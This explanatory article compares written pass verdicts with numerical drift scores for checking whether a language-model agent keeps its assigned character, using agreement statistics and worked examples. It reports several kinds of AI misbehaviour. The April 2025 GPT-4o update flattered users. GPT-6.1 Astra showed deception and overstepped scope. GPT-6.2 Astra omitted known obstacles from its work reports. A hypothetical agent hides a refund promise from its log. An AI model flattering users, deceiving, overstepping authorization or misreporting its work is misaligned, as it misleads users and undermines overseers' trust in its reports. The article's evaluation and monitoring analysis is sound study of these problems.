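# Written pass verdicts and numerical drift scores in judging whether a language model kept its character

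## What a pass verdict and a drift score are

Companies that deploy a language model as an agent usually give it a character through training or instructions. This character consists of the traits, values, manner and limits the agent is meant to show. Evaluators have two common ways to check whether the agent kept its character over a long conversation. One is a verdict, a written judgment that is usually pass or fail. The other is a drift score, a number that measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from some reference.

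Suppose a shop instructs its support agent to be formal and never to promise a refund. The agent talks with one customer for 40 turns, then writes "pass, character held" in its log. Over the same 40 turns, its drift score doubles. The verdict and the score could both be right if the agent moved from long formal sentences to short formal ones and promised nothing. But the agent may instead have promised a refund at turn 31 and left that out of the log. The shop can't tell which happened from the log entry and the score alone.

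### Where verdicts and scores come from

The log line is a self-report, because the agent is judging itself. A person or a judge model can write the verdict instead. A judge model is a second language model that grades the agent's output, usually with a rubric (a written set of grading criteria). Graders also differ in how much of the conversation they have. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding assistants keep their usual assistant manner during long work sessions. Its judge model was given one question and one answer at a time, with no information about how late in the session the answer came. An agent that grades itself has the whole conversation in its context, including whatever made it drift.

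A drift score can draw on several kinds of evidence, and the simplest is wording. Without using a judge, Ding and colleagues counted six features of each answer, including hedges such as "as an AI", expressive phrases such as "I love", paragraph breaks and length. A score can also draw on answers to probes, which are fixed questions that the evaluator asks the agent at chosen points. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating dialogues between personas, turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then measures how far the answer lies from the one the agent gave before the conversation began.

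Drift scores can also come from rubric grades. In *PersonaGym*, Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024) had two judge models grade every response from 1 to 5 on five tasks, including speech habits and choice of action, and averaged the grades. The average measures closeness to a persona, and an evaluator can get a drift score from it by comparing late responses with early ones. Finally, drift scores can come from internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing a reply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction in activation space that separates the models' default assistant from the average of the other characters. A model's position along that direction serves as a drift score, which an evaluator can obtain without reading a transcript.

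### Form and material

A rubric grade is a number, but it also gives a verdict when there is a pass mark. A grade of 4 passes if the pass mark is 3, and a hundred such verdicts can be combined into a pass rate. Whether a result is expressed in words or as a number is separate from whether it is based on what the agent says about itself or on what it does. People often confuse these two distinctions and assume that numbers measure behaviour and verdicts are opinions.

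Both words and numbers can be based on either an agent's description of itself or its behaviour. The log line is the agent's own description in words. A supervisor who reads the 40 turns and writes "fail" is putting a judgement of behaviour into words, while a count of hedges is a number based on behaviour. Numbers based on self-description cause the most confusion. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) defines a persistence score in which the evaluator asks an agent in each session for a text such as a summary of who it is and what it is trying to do. The score is calculated from the distance between each summary and the next, and a value near 1 means that the summaries hardly change. The arithmetic is sound, but the score is still based on self-report, so an agent that always wrote the same paragraph about its formality would score close to 1 even if it promised refunds every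 day.

Questionnaire scores likewise summarize what a model says about its conduct, however many times the questions are repeated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model 300 statements about typical conduct 30 times and computed trait scores from the answers. *AgentHabit* (2026) collected both self-reports and observations of behaviour from 14 models. Each model chose the option that best described its typical behaviour on 23 aspects of everyday tasks, and its answers only partly matched what it did when it carried out the tasks.

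Some measures fall between conduct and self-report, and their classification depends on how the evaluator uses the answer. One of Ding and colleagues' probes asks for the agent's favourite programming language. The answer is a self-description, but they treat it as conduct: they grade whether the agent commits to an answer or hedges, as the trained assistant does in a fresh chat, regardless of whether the preference is real. *SPASM* compares the content of answers, and one of its probes asks about the persona's motivation, so its score is closer to self-report. Activations fit neither category well. They accompany the agent's conduct, and an evaluator can read them without trusting what the agent says.

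### Four outcomes

To combine a verdict with a drift score, the evaluator needs a threshold above which drift counts as high. A doubling of the score is not a suitable threshold, because a rise from .02 to .04 may be the ordinary difference between two greetings, while a rise from .3 to .6 may not be. Once the evaluator has set a threshold, four results are possible, since a pass or a fail can each occur with high or low drift.

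| | Low drift | High drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | Character probably kept, unless reader and score share a blind spot | Harmless change of style, a fault the reader missed, or a bad reference |
| **Fail** | A fault the score does not register, a reader who is too strict, or a bad reference | Character probably lost |

The shop got a pass verdict with a high drift score. The harmless explanation is that the model's style changed while its conduct stayed the same. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) distinguish style (how an agent sounds) from stance (what it recommends, refuses or disputes). They ran two characters, one sceptical and one earnest, on the same model and asked both how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel. The voices were unmistakably different, but most of the advice was the same. A score that counts wording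 would show a large difference between the two answers. Brennan and Cheong also hold that a consistent agent need not respond the same way to everyone. For example, a warm agent should answer a grieving user differently from a user who is planning a trip.

The less innocent explanation is that the reader missed something, such as one sentence about a refund in a long paragraph on delivery dates. You can't tell from the size of the score which explanation is right. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the default assistant, but a model playing the demon answered harmful requests more often. Distance is therefore a reason to reread the transcript, but it doesn't show what kind of change took place.

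A fail with low drift often means that a small fault in wording made a large difference to the meaning. Embeddings are weak at detecting such faults. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence stating that additional funding "may be available" with its negation, "may not be available". Their cosine similarity is .98, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Changing "may be" to "may very well be", which hardly alters the meaning, gives a lower similarity of .96. The shop worries about similar sentences, such as "A refund may be available".

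The problem affects more than one embedding model. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and compared the first sentence in each pair with its partner and with its own negation. Even among pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the negation was closer than the partner in roughly 23% of cases, averaged over the embedding models.

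A bad reference can produce either disagreement. If the shop measures drift from the agent's opening turns, and the agent was already promising refunds in those turns, the agent can keep promising them with a drift score near zero. Brennan and Cheong encountered a real case of a bad reference when they moved a six-persona research assistant to a new development environment. Three of the specified personas were missing, and three that nobody had specified had replaced them. An evaluator who used the deployed system as the reference would have accurately measured drift from the wrong set of personas.

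References can also be too rigid. An agent 40 turns into a conversation has far more text in its context than it had at turn one, and length alone may change its answers. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each answer with one the same model gave after meaningless filler of equal length and turn structure. An agent that correctly plays a developing character will also score worse against a fixed reference. *ArcANE* (2026), a test of models that play characters from novels, has a judge model grade each answer against a reference for that phase of the story.

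### Terms for judging the measurements

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users think it measures. If a judge model reads the same 100 transcripts twice and gives the same verdict on 96 of them, its test–retest agreement is 96%, which is high reliability. If the agent lost its character in 20 of those transcripts and the judge passed all 20 both times, its verdicts have little validity for finding lapses.

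*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that is asked to choose the better of two responses and always picks the one in position A. Its choices are perfectly repeatable, but it hasn't judged the responses. Among the judge models tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to this. Both had test–retest reliability of at least .95, yet their choices depended noticeably on which response came first.

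Whether a comparison of verdicts measures validity or reliability depends on what the verdicts are compared with. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that agreement with a gold standard is called validity and agreement with another rater is called reliability. Character has no gold standard like the one a blood test might have. Evaluators usually use a careful human reading instead, although careful readers disagree.

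Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If four transcripts have drift scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a person rates their loss of character at 2, 4, 6 and 8, *r* is 1. Ratings of 8, 6, 4 and 2 give −1, and ratings of 4, 8, 2 and 6 give 0. Correlation doesn't depend on how high or low the numbers are overall, so even a perfect correlation with human ratings doesn't establish which drift scores should count as a pass.

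Contreras's questionnaire had high reliability but low validity. Answers to items on the same trait were very consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least .930), but the scores had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of how the same models behaved. When human raters and judge models both rated the behaviour itself, their ratings correlated at .51. Noise in the human ratings does not explain the .09, because by Contreras's calculation those ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations between .55 and .78.

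A judge's sensitivity is the share it passes of the transcripts where the agent kept its character, and its specificity is the share it fails of the transcripts where the agent lost its character. (A positive result here is a pass, unlike in medical tests, where it indicates disease.) Suppose the agent kept its character in 80 of 100 transcripts and lost it in 20. A judge that passes 72 of the 80 has a sensitivity of .90, and if it fails 14 of the 20, its specificity is .70. It passes 78 transcripts in all, close to the true 80, because the 8 it wrongly fails are nearly offset by the 6 it wrongly passes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a judge with sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, which passes every transcript whether or not the agent kept its character.

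Kappa is the agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. With *Po* for the observed share of agreement and *Pe* for the share expected by chance,

kappa = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The chance term, *Pe*, depends on how often each rater passes transcripts. If two raters each pass 95 of 100 transcripts and their verdicts are unrelated, they would be expected to both pass .95 × .95 = .9025 of them and both fail .05 × .05 = .0025, so *Pe* is .905. Each row below describes two raters who agree on 90 of 100 transcripts. The bottom two rows use counts from Shankar and Bangdiwala.

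| Both pass | Only rater A passes | Only rater B passes | Both fail | *Po* | *Pe* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | .90 | .50 | .80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | .90 | .82 | .44 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | .90 | .905 | −.05 |

In the bottom row nearly everything passes, and the raters agree nine times in ten, slightly less often than chance would predict. The same pattern appears in real ratings. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators sort 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities. Agreement was 84% but kappa was only .04, because almost every trial fell under "individuals". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their boundaries, reports a kappa of .85 between a judge model and human annotators on one measure, but −.01 and −.02 on two others where violations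 hardly ever occurred. Kappa would be similarly low for a well-behaved support agent, because nearly all of its transcripts would pass.

Statisticians disagree about the remedy. Zec and colleagues prefer a coefficient called AC1, and Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic. Both stay close to raw agreement when one category dominates, and on the bottom row they are .89 and .895. Those values would mislead an evaluator looking for rare lapses, because the two raters did not agree on a single fail. The low kappa is a more useful warning, as long as nobody takes it as proof that the raters are careless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures for this reason. Another remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to compute agreement on passes and on fails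 separately. On the bottom row that gives .95 for passes and 0 for fails.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that when trusted labels exist, an evaluator choosing a judge model should drop kappa, because the aim is accuracy rather than consistency with another rater. Sensitivity and specificity measure accuracy, but they need enough transcripts both with and without lapses. If only five of 100 labelled transcripts contain a lapse, changing the verdict on one of those five moves specificity by 20 percentage points.

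## The case for trusting a reader's verdict

When a written verdict and a drift score conflict, the evaluator has to decide which to believe. Some people would trust the verdict over the score if the reader knows what character the agent should have and has either read its conversations closely or talked with it at length. They still measure drift, but when such a reader disagrees with the measurements, they suspect the measurements first.

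One reason to trust a reader's verdict is that a reader can judge character as a whole. Suppose the shop's support agent begins to apologise sooner and to correct customers less often. Either change alone might be an improvement, but together they may mean that the agent now gives way to anyone who complains. A person reading the conversation would probably notice this, while a score that tracks apologies and corrections separately would show two small changes.

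A reader can also notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit had not shown up as a drop in any test score. OpenAI eventually traced it to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures.

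A reader can also tell a lapse from a change that fits the situation. When OpenAI looked for other creature words in the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word count can't separate the habit from legitimate use, because the difference depends on the surrounding sentences. Likewise, if the shop's agent became gentler with a grieving customer, its drift score would rise, but a reader would see why.

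In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that training a model's character takes "a qualitative eye" and deep intuition. He quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, typically because the company is measuring the wrong thing. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's published tests would catch a new alignment problem in that model, and relied instead on "the gestalt", including how people were reacting to it.

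### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of readers noticing a problem that the numbers didn't show is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

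The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

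Before launch, the update went through OpenAI's four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Long hands-on sessions by staff who knew how the model should behave | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
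| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No launch test for sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI then had to choose between good results and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, mentions one user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

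OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a problem that its metrics missed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), included a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Three days later, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. It also promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good, so that either kind of signal could stop a release.

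### What OpenAI has done since

By November 2025, OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests covered mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Both GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test than the versions they replaced, but OpenAI released them and said it was investigating. However, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor in early measurements with real users. Users of both models also complained of overfamiliarity, which may or may not be the same problem.

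In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, adds that the model had improved on laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it persist when a task gets difficult.

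Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model performed poorly on instruction-following tests and showed more deception than its predecessors in internal testing. The cancellation shows that bad behaviour can now block a launch at OpenAI. Because the test results were also bad, it doesn't show whether a reader's unease can outweigh good numbers.

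Measured faults of this kind also don't always stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

The harder promise was to hold back a model when testers are uneasy about it, even if it scores well. None of these launches is an example. The closest is GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them and launched the model, which seems proportionate for a harmless quirk.

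### How much the case proves

It is unclear what the GPT-4o testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who helped interview more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

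Both accounts could be true, since testers can discuss a problem without recording it in a formal review. But the case for trusting readers is stronger if the testers identified sycophancy, because then they had found the fault and OpenAI ignored them. If they only disliked the tone, they had noticed that something was wrong without knowing what. Nobody could have inferred from a complaint about style that the model would encourage impulsive actions, and people who were used to the old version might have made the same complaint.

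Lambert, who favours qualitative judgement, concedes that a tester's unease is hard to interpret. Odd models are common during development, and testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. The value of their unease as a warning therefore depends on how often they feel it about models that are fine.

Suppose 10 of 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10. If they also feel uneasy about 27 of the 90 sound updates, only 8 of their 35 warnings are right, or 23%. If they feel uneasy about just 3 of the sound updates, 8 of their 11 warnings are right, or 73%. The GPT-4o episode is compatible with either figure. Deciding between them would require a record of every update that made testers uneasy, including those that turned out well. OpenAI's account doesn't include one, and people forget false alarms more easily than a warning that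 came true in public.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. They do not report what the vibe check found in March, so the testers may have missed the same fault a month earlier. If they instead objected and OpenAI overruled them, the case for listening to them is stronger.

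A defender of the reader can reply that a warning may be worth heeding even if such warnings are usually wrong. A false alarm causes some delay and further testing, whereas a missed fault can hurt people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't attribute these cases to the April update, which was live for only a few days. Still, harm on that scale is a good reason to investigate a warning with a 23% chance of being right, though a weaker reason to cancel a launch on the warning alone.

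The case is also weaker evidence against measurement than it first appears. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests measured ability, usefulness and popularity, but none measured drift in sycophancy, such as the change between the March and April versions in how often the model praised a bad idea. OpenAI could measure the fault once it had recognised it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* gives the company's figure for GPT-5, a reduction in sycophancy of more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. In April 2025, the testers could react to the fault even though OpenAI had not yet built a test for it.

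### Why a fail carries more weight than a pass

Readers leaned towards failing GPT-4o, although the numbers suggested a pass. The shop has the opposite conflict, a pass with a high drift score. The GPT-4o case gives little support to the shop's pass, because a fail and a pass rest on different evidence.

A reader who fails a transcript can point to an example. If the reader says that the agent promised a refund at turn 31, the shop can check that turn. If the promise is there, the agent broke its instructions, regardless of the drift score or how reliable the reader usually is. A pass takes longer to check because it is a claim about all 40 turns. It can be trusted only if the reader looked at every turn and knew what would count as a lapse, and the word "pass" doesn't show whether the reader studied the transcript or skimmed it.

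Even close reading can miss some faults, because they exist only across many answers. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A reader who graded answers one at a time could correctly pass each one and never discover the habit. Sycophancy is partly a fault of this kind, since a compliment is fine once but not in every answer. A single example of such a fault isn't enough to justify a fail either. The few goblins the safety researcher saw were a reason to count how often the word appeared, and the count showed that it had become more common.

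A fail without an example, such as "slightly off", is weaker because nobody else can check it. The obvious next step would have been to ask the testers which answers had bothered them and look for more like those. Going by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, the testers could have helped, because over-the-top validation is specific enough for someone to count.

OpenAI's commitment of May 2025 has the same asymmetry. It allows OpenAI to block a model that scores well if testers are uneasy about it, but does not provide for releasing a model that scores badly if testers approve of it.

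A pass deserves more weight when the reader has seen the drift score and can explain it. Suppose the shop's score began to rise at turn 20, and the reader finds that the customer asked for shorter replies at that point. The reader can then check whether the later replies differ from the earlier ones only in length. If so, the reader can support the pass with an explanation of the high score that someone else can verify, which is missing from the agent's log entry.

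## The case for numerical drift scores

The shop's score began to rise at turn 20, so the reader knew to look there and traced the high score to a customer's request. An evaluator who relies mainly on scores would routinely work this way, using them to choose which transcripts people read and to judge whether one version of an agent had drifted more than the previous one.

One reason to use numerical drift scores is that they are repeatable. Two people who put the same 40 turns through the same embedding model and formula get the same number, whereas two readers may well disagree. The shop could therefore compare this month's agent with last month's, a comparison OpenAI lacked when it tested the April update to GPT-4o.

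A score can also detect change that is too slow for a reader to notice. If each of the agent's replies were 3% shorter than the one before, nobody would see the difference between neighbouring replies, but the fortieth would be less than a third as long as the first. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes a score for a related problem, in which each step of a long conversation looks correct but the whole moves away from what the user wanted.

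Good writing also has less influence on a numerical score than on a written verdict. If an agent promised a refund but explained skillfully that it was only describing the shop's policy, a reader might let it pass, while a count of promises would stay the same. The explanation could still change a score averaged from a judge model's grades, because the judge reads it too.

### Distance between embeddings

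You can picture an embedding as an arrow. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two arrows and ignores their lengths. To calculate it, multiply the two embeddings entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. Real embeddings often have a thousand entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the shop asks its agent to describe itself in three separate sessions, and the descriptions have these embeddings:

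*F*₁ = (1, 0), *F*₂ = (.8, .6), *F*₃ = (.6, .8).

Each arrow has length 1, so the division changes nothing. The similarity of the first two is 1 × .8 + 0 × .6 = .8. Distance is 1 minus similarity, so they are .2 apart. By the same method, the second and third descriptions are .04 apart, and the first and third are .4 apart.

The persistence score of Perrier and Bennett turns such distances into one number:

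persistence = average of max(0, 1 − *d*(*F*ₜ, *F*ₜ₊₁) / (*M* + ε)).

Here *d* is the distance between one session's description and the next, *M* is the largest distance between any two descriptions in the run, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, *M* is .4. The first step contributes 1 − .2/.4 = .5 and the second contributes 1 − .04/.4 = .9, so persistence is .7.

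Dividing by the run's own largest distance gives odd results. If every distance in the example were ten times smaller, persistence would still be .7. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions scores about 0, because every step equals the largest distance in the run. An agent whose description turns by 10 degrees between sessions is at right angles to where it began after ten sessions, with a similarity of 0, but its persistence is .98. The formula gives a nearly perfect score to the kind of slow change that scores are supposed to catch.

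With only two sessions, there is only one distance between descriptions, and it is also the largest, so persistence is 1 if the descriptions are identical and close to 0 otherwise. Perrier and Bennett designed their persistence experiment around two sessions, and the persistence scores in their main results are all 0 or 1.

Measuring every description against the first one avoids these problems, and Perrier and Bennett also did this. In one run the distance stayed low, jumped around turn 11 and then settled at the higher level. They also tracked separate parts of the agent's profile. By turn 6 its stated role and version had moved considerably, while its main directive and catchphrase had stayed fairly stable. A shop that cares about one instruction would want to measure that instruction's distance separately, since the total can rise for reasons that don't matter to the shop.

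Their recovery score uses a fixed reference too. In their design for this test, an agent with the role of guarding private data receives a misleading instruction to collect users' email addresses for a marketing campaign, followed by a weak or a strong correction. The score is the share of the drift that the correction removes:

recovery = max(0, 1 − *d*(corrected, reference) / (*d*(drifted, reference) + ε)).

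With a reference of (1, 0), a drifted answer of (.6, .8) and a corrected answer of (.96, .28), the distance falls from .4 to .04 and recovery is .9. If the drift had been only .05, the same remaining distance of .04 would give a recovery of .2, so an evaluator needs to see the distances as well as the score.

Perrier and Bennett also looked at whether identity scores tracked how well an agent planned. They gave GPT-4o-mini a profile, ran the identity tests, and then had it fill in a multi-stage plan over several turns while another model inserted irrelevant text. A grading model compared each plan with an ideal one.

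The scores had no simple relationship to how well the agent planned. The agent almost always failed the test of stating its assigned name and role, yet it planned well when it had tools. Its persistence score was perfect with and without a stored memory of the earlier session, but its plans were better without the memory. It also planned well when its recovery score indicated that it had not recovered. The closest link was between inconsistent answers to reworded questions and mediocre plans. The shop therefore can't treat a good identity score as a sign that its agent is doing the job well. The scores could still be useful as measures of character, because an agent can plan well in the wrong role.

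### Answers about values and feelings

*SPASM* applies embedding distance to a model that plays a person with an assigned background and mood. Its three probes ask what values guide the persona's decisions in this situation, how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of life. The model answers them in separate calls, so that the answers don't become part of the dialogue. For each question,

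drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the answer before the conversation and the later one.

The score is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and can't exceed 2. The reasoning is that a model still following its persona should give answers with much the same meaning, and that an embedding should change little when only the phrasing changes.

The experiment showed each model the conversation so far in one of two formats, an ordinary transcript with role labels or a version that relabelled every message as coming from the model itself or from its partner. The test covered 50 personas, with three conversations of at most 20 messages for each. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini talked using the ordinary transcript, drift built up gradually on all three questions. Relabelling reduced it, most clearly on the question about stress, where the difference was .042.

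People who read the conversations found a large change, although the difference in score looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 2. Without seeing any automatic verdicts, they looked for "echoing", in which one speaker takes over the other's role or point of view. In the sampled conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, they found echoing in 82% of those with the ordinary transcript and in none with the relabelled one. The relabelled transcript did better by both measures. This is good evidence for using the score to compare two versions of a system. It is weaker evidence for using the score on a single transcript, because the comparison doesn't establish that the conversations with the most drift were the ones with echoing.

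Probe scores can also change because of the questions. If a question asks which values are guiding the model in "this situation", the answer may be different at message 20 because the situation has changed since the start. Wording also affects scores even when the model stays the same, so a score is repeatable only if the wording is fixed. In *Personascope* (2026), a test of how deeply models take on personas, Berczi, Kim and colleagues replaced some leading questions with open ones. On an item about whether a model playing Voldemort would justify its claims in character, the score fell from .94 to .55.

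### Similarity to good and bad examples

Distance from a reference doesn't show whether an agent has improved or got worse. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) adds a direction by comparing text with two sets of example sentences, one describing conduct the user wants and the other describing mistakes. In this tool for coding assistants, one desired example describes checking a newly deployed website at its live address, and one undesired example describes seeing that the service is running and assuming the deployment worked.

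Compass embeds a new piece of text and computes its cosine similarity with every example. It then takes the three closest desired examples and averages their similarities, does the same for the undesired examples, and subtracts the second average from the first. (The averages can weight examples differently, but all weights start out equal.) For example, if the desired similarities are .62, .58 and .54 (average .58) and the undesired ones are .53, .50 and .47 (average .50), the score is .08.

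Wang calls the result "drift," but high scores are good. A score above .05 counts as aligned, and one below −.032 counts as a deviation. A similarity of .538 or more to any single undesired example also triggers a warning.

Compass scores the user's prompt, before the agent has replied. In the shop, a customer who demanded a guaranteed refund could lower the score whether or not the agent gave in. The score could be useful as an early warning, but it doesn't measure the agent's behaviour. The shop could apply the same formula to the agent's replies, but Wang's accuracy figures don't cover that use.

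Those figures are AUCs ("area under the curve"), which measure how well a score ranks two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen aligned prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deviating prompt, with ties counting as half. If two aligned prompts score .08 and .01 and two deviating prompts score .03 and −.05, only one of the four possible pairs, .01 against .03, is in the wrong order, so the AUC is .75. Random ranking would give .5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

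Wang used 100 synthetic prompts, half aligned and half deviating, and changed the method one step at a time.

| Version of Compass | AUC |
|---|---|
| Examples written as general maxims | .506 |
| Examples rewritten as first-person descriptions of tasks | .793 |
| Three closest examples used instead of the average of all | .794 |
| Multilingual embedding model | .835 |
| Ten more undesired examples, based on earlier errors | .923 |

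The two changes to the examples account for .38 of the total gain of .42. The first version used maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" and ranked prompts no better than chance. According to Wang, this is because embeddings are sensitive to grammatical form. An abstract maxim doesn't resemble anything a user types, so its similarity was low for good and bad prompts alike. Even a simple keyword match without embeddings reached .62 on the same prompts.

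The version with maxims is a serious problem for the argument from repeatability because it was reliable but had no validity, and nobody could have discovered this without prompts that someone had already labelled.

The last row overstates the accuracy, as Wang acknowledges, because the ten new examples came from prompts in the test set that Compass had misclassified. The AUC was .83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions. A judge model labelled those prompts, so the figure measures agreement with the judge, whose accuracy is uncertain.

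Wang also tested whether a warning from Compass improves an assistant's next reply. Six models answered 20 deviating prompts with and without the warning, and another model graded the replies from 0 to 1. The average score rose by .01, which could easily be chance. Scores for resisting the invention of past agreements rose by .07, which was statistically significant, while scores for the other three kinds of conduct did not change significantly.

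### Projection of internal activations

Wording can stay polite and formal while something changes in how the model produces it. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can look for that change directly. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is one way of doing so. They built it separately for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in these steps:

1. For each of the 275 roles, they combined five instructions to play the role with the same 240 questions, and so obtained 1,200 answers.
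2. A judge model graded how fully each answer expressed the role, and they dropped the answers that didn't express it.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role.
4. They made a default vector from answers to the same questions without a role.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default vector. The result is the axis.

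To score a reply, the evaluator averages its activations and projects them onto the axis, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the axis is (.6, .8), which has length 1. A reply with average activations of (10, 5) has a projection of 6 + 4 = 10. A later reply at (5, 2.5) has a projection of 5, so it has moved away from the Assistant end. A reply at (2, 11) also has a projection of 10, although it is far from the first reply, because movement at right angles to the axis doesn't change the projection.

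A projection ignores some movement in a model's activations, which is partly an advantage. Lu and colleagues found that their persona dimensions accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. They think the rest probably includes content and sentence structure. A distance between whole embeddings mixes the topic of a reply with its character, and a projection should leave out more of the topic. But it also misses any change of character in a direction it doesn't measure.

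Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's normal range during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation tended to keep a model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience tended to move it away.

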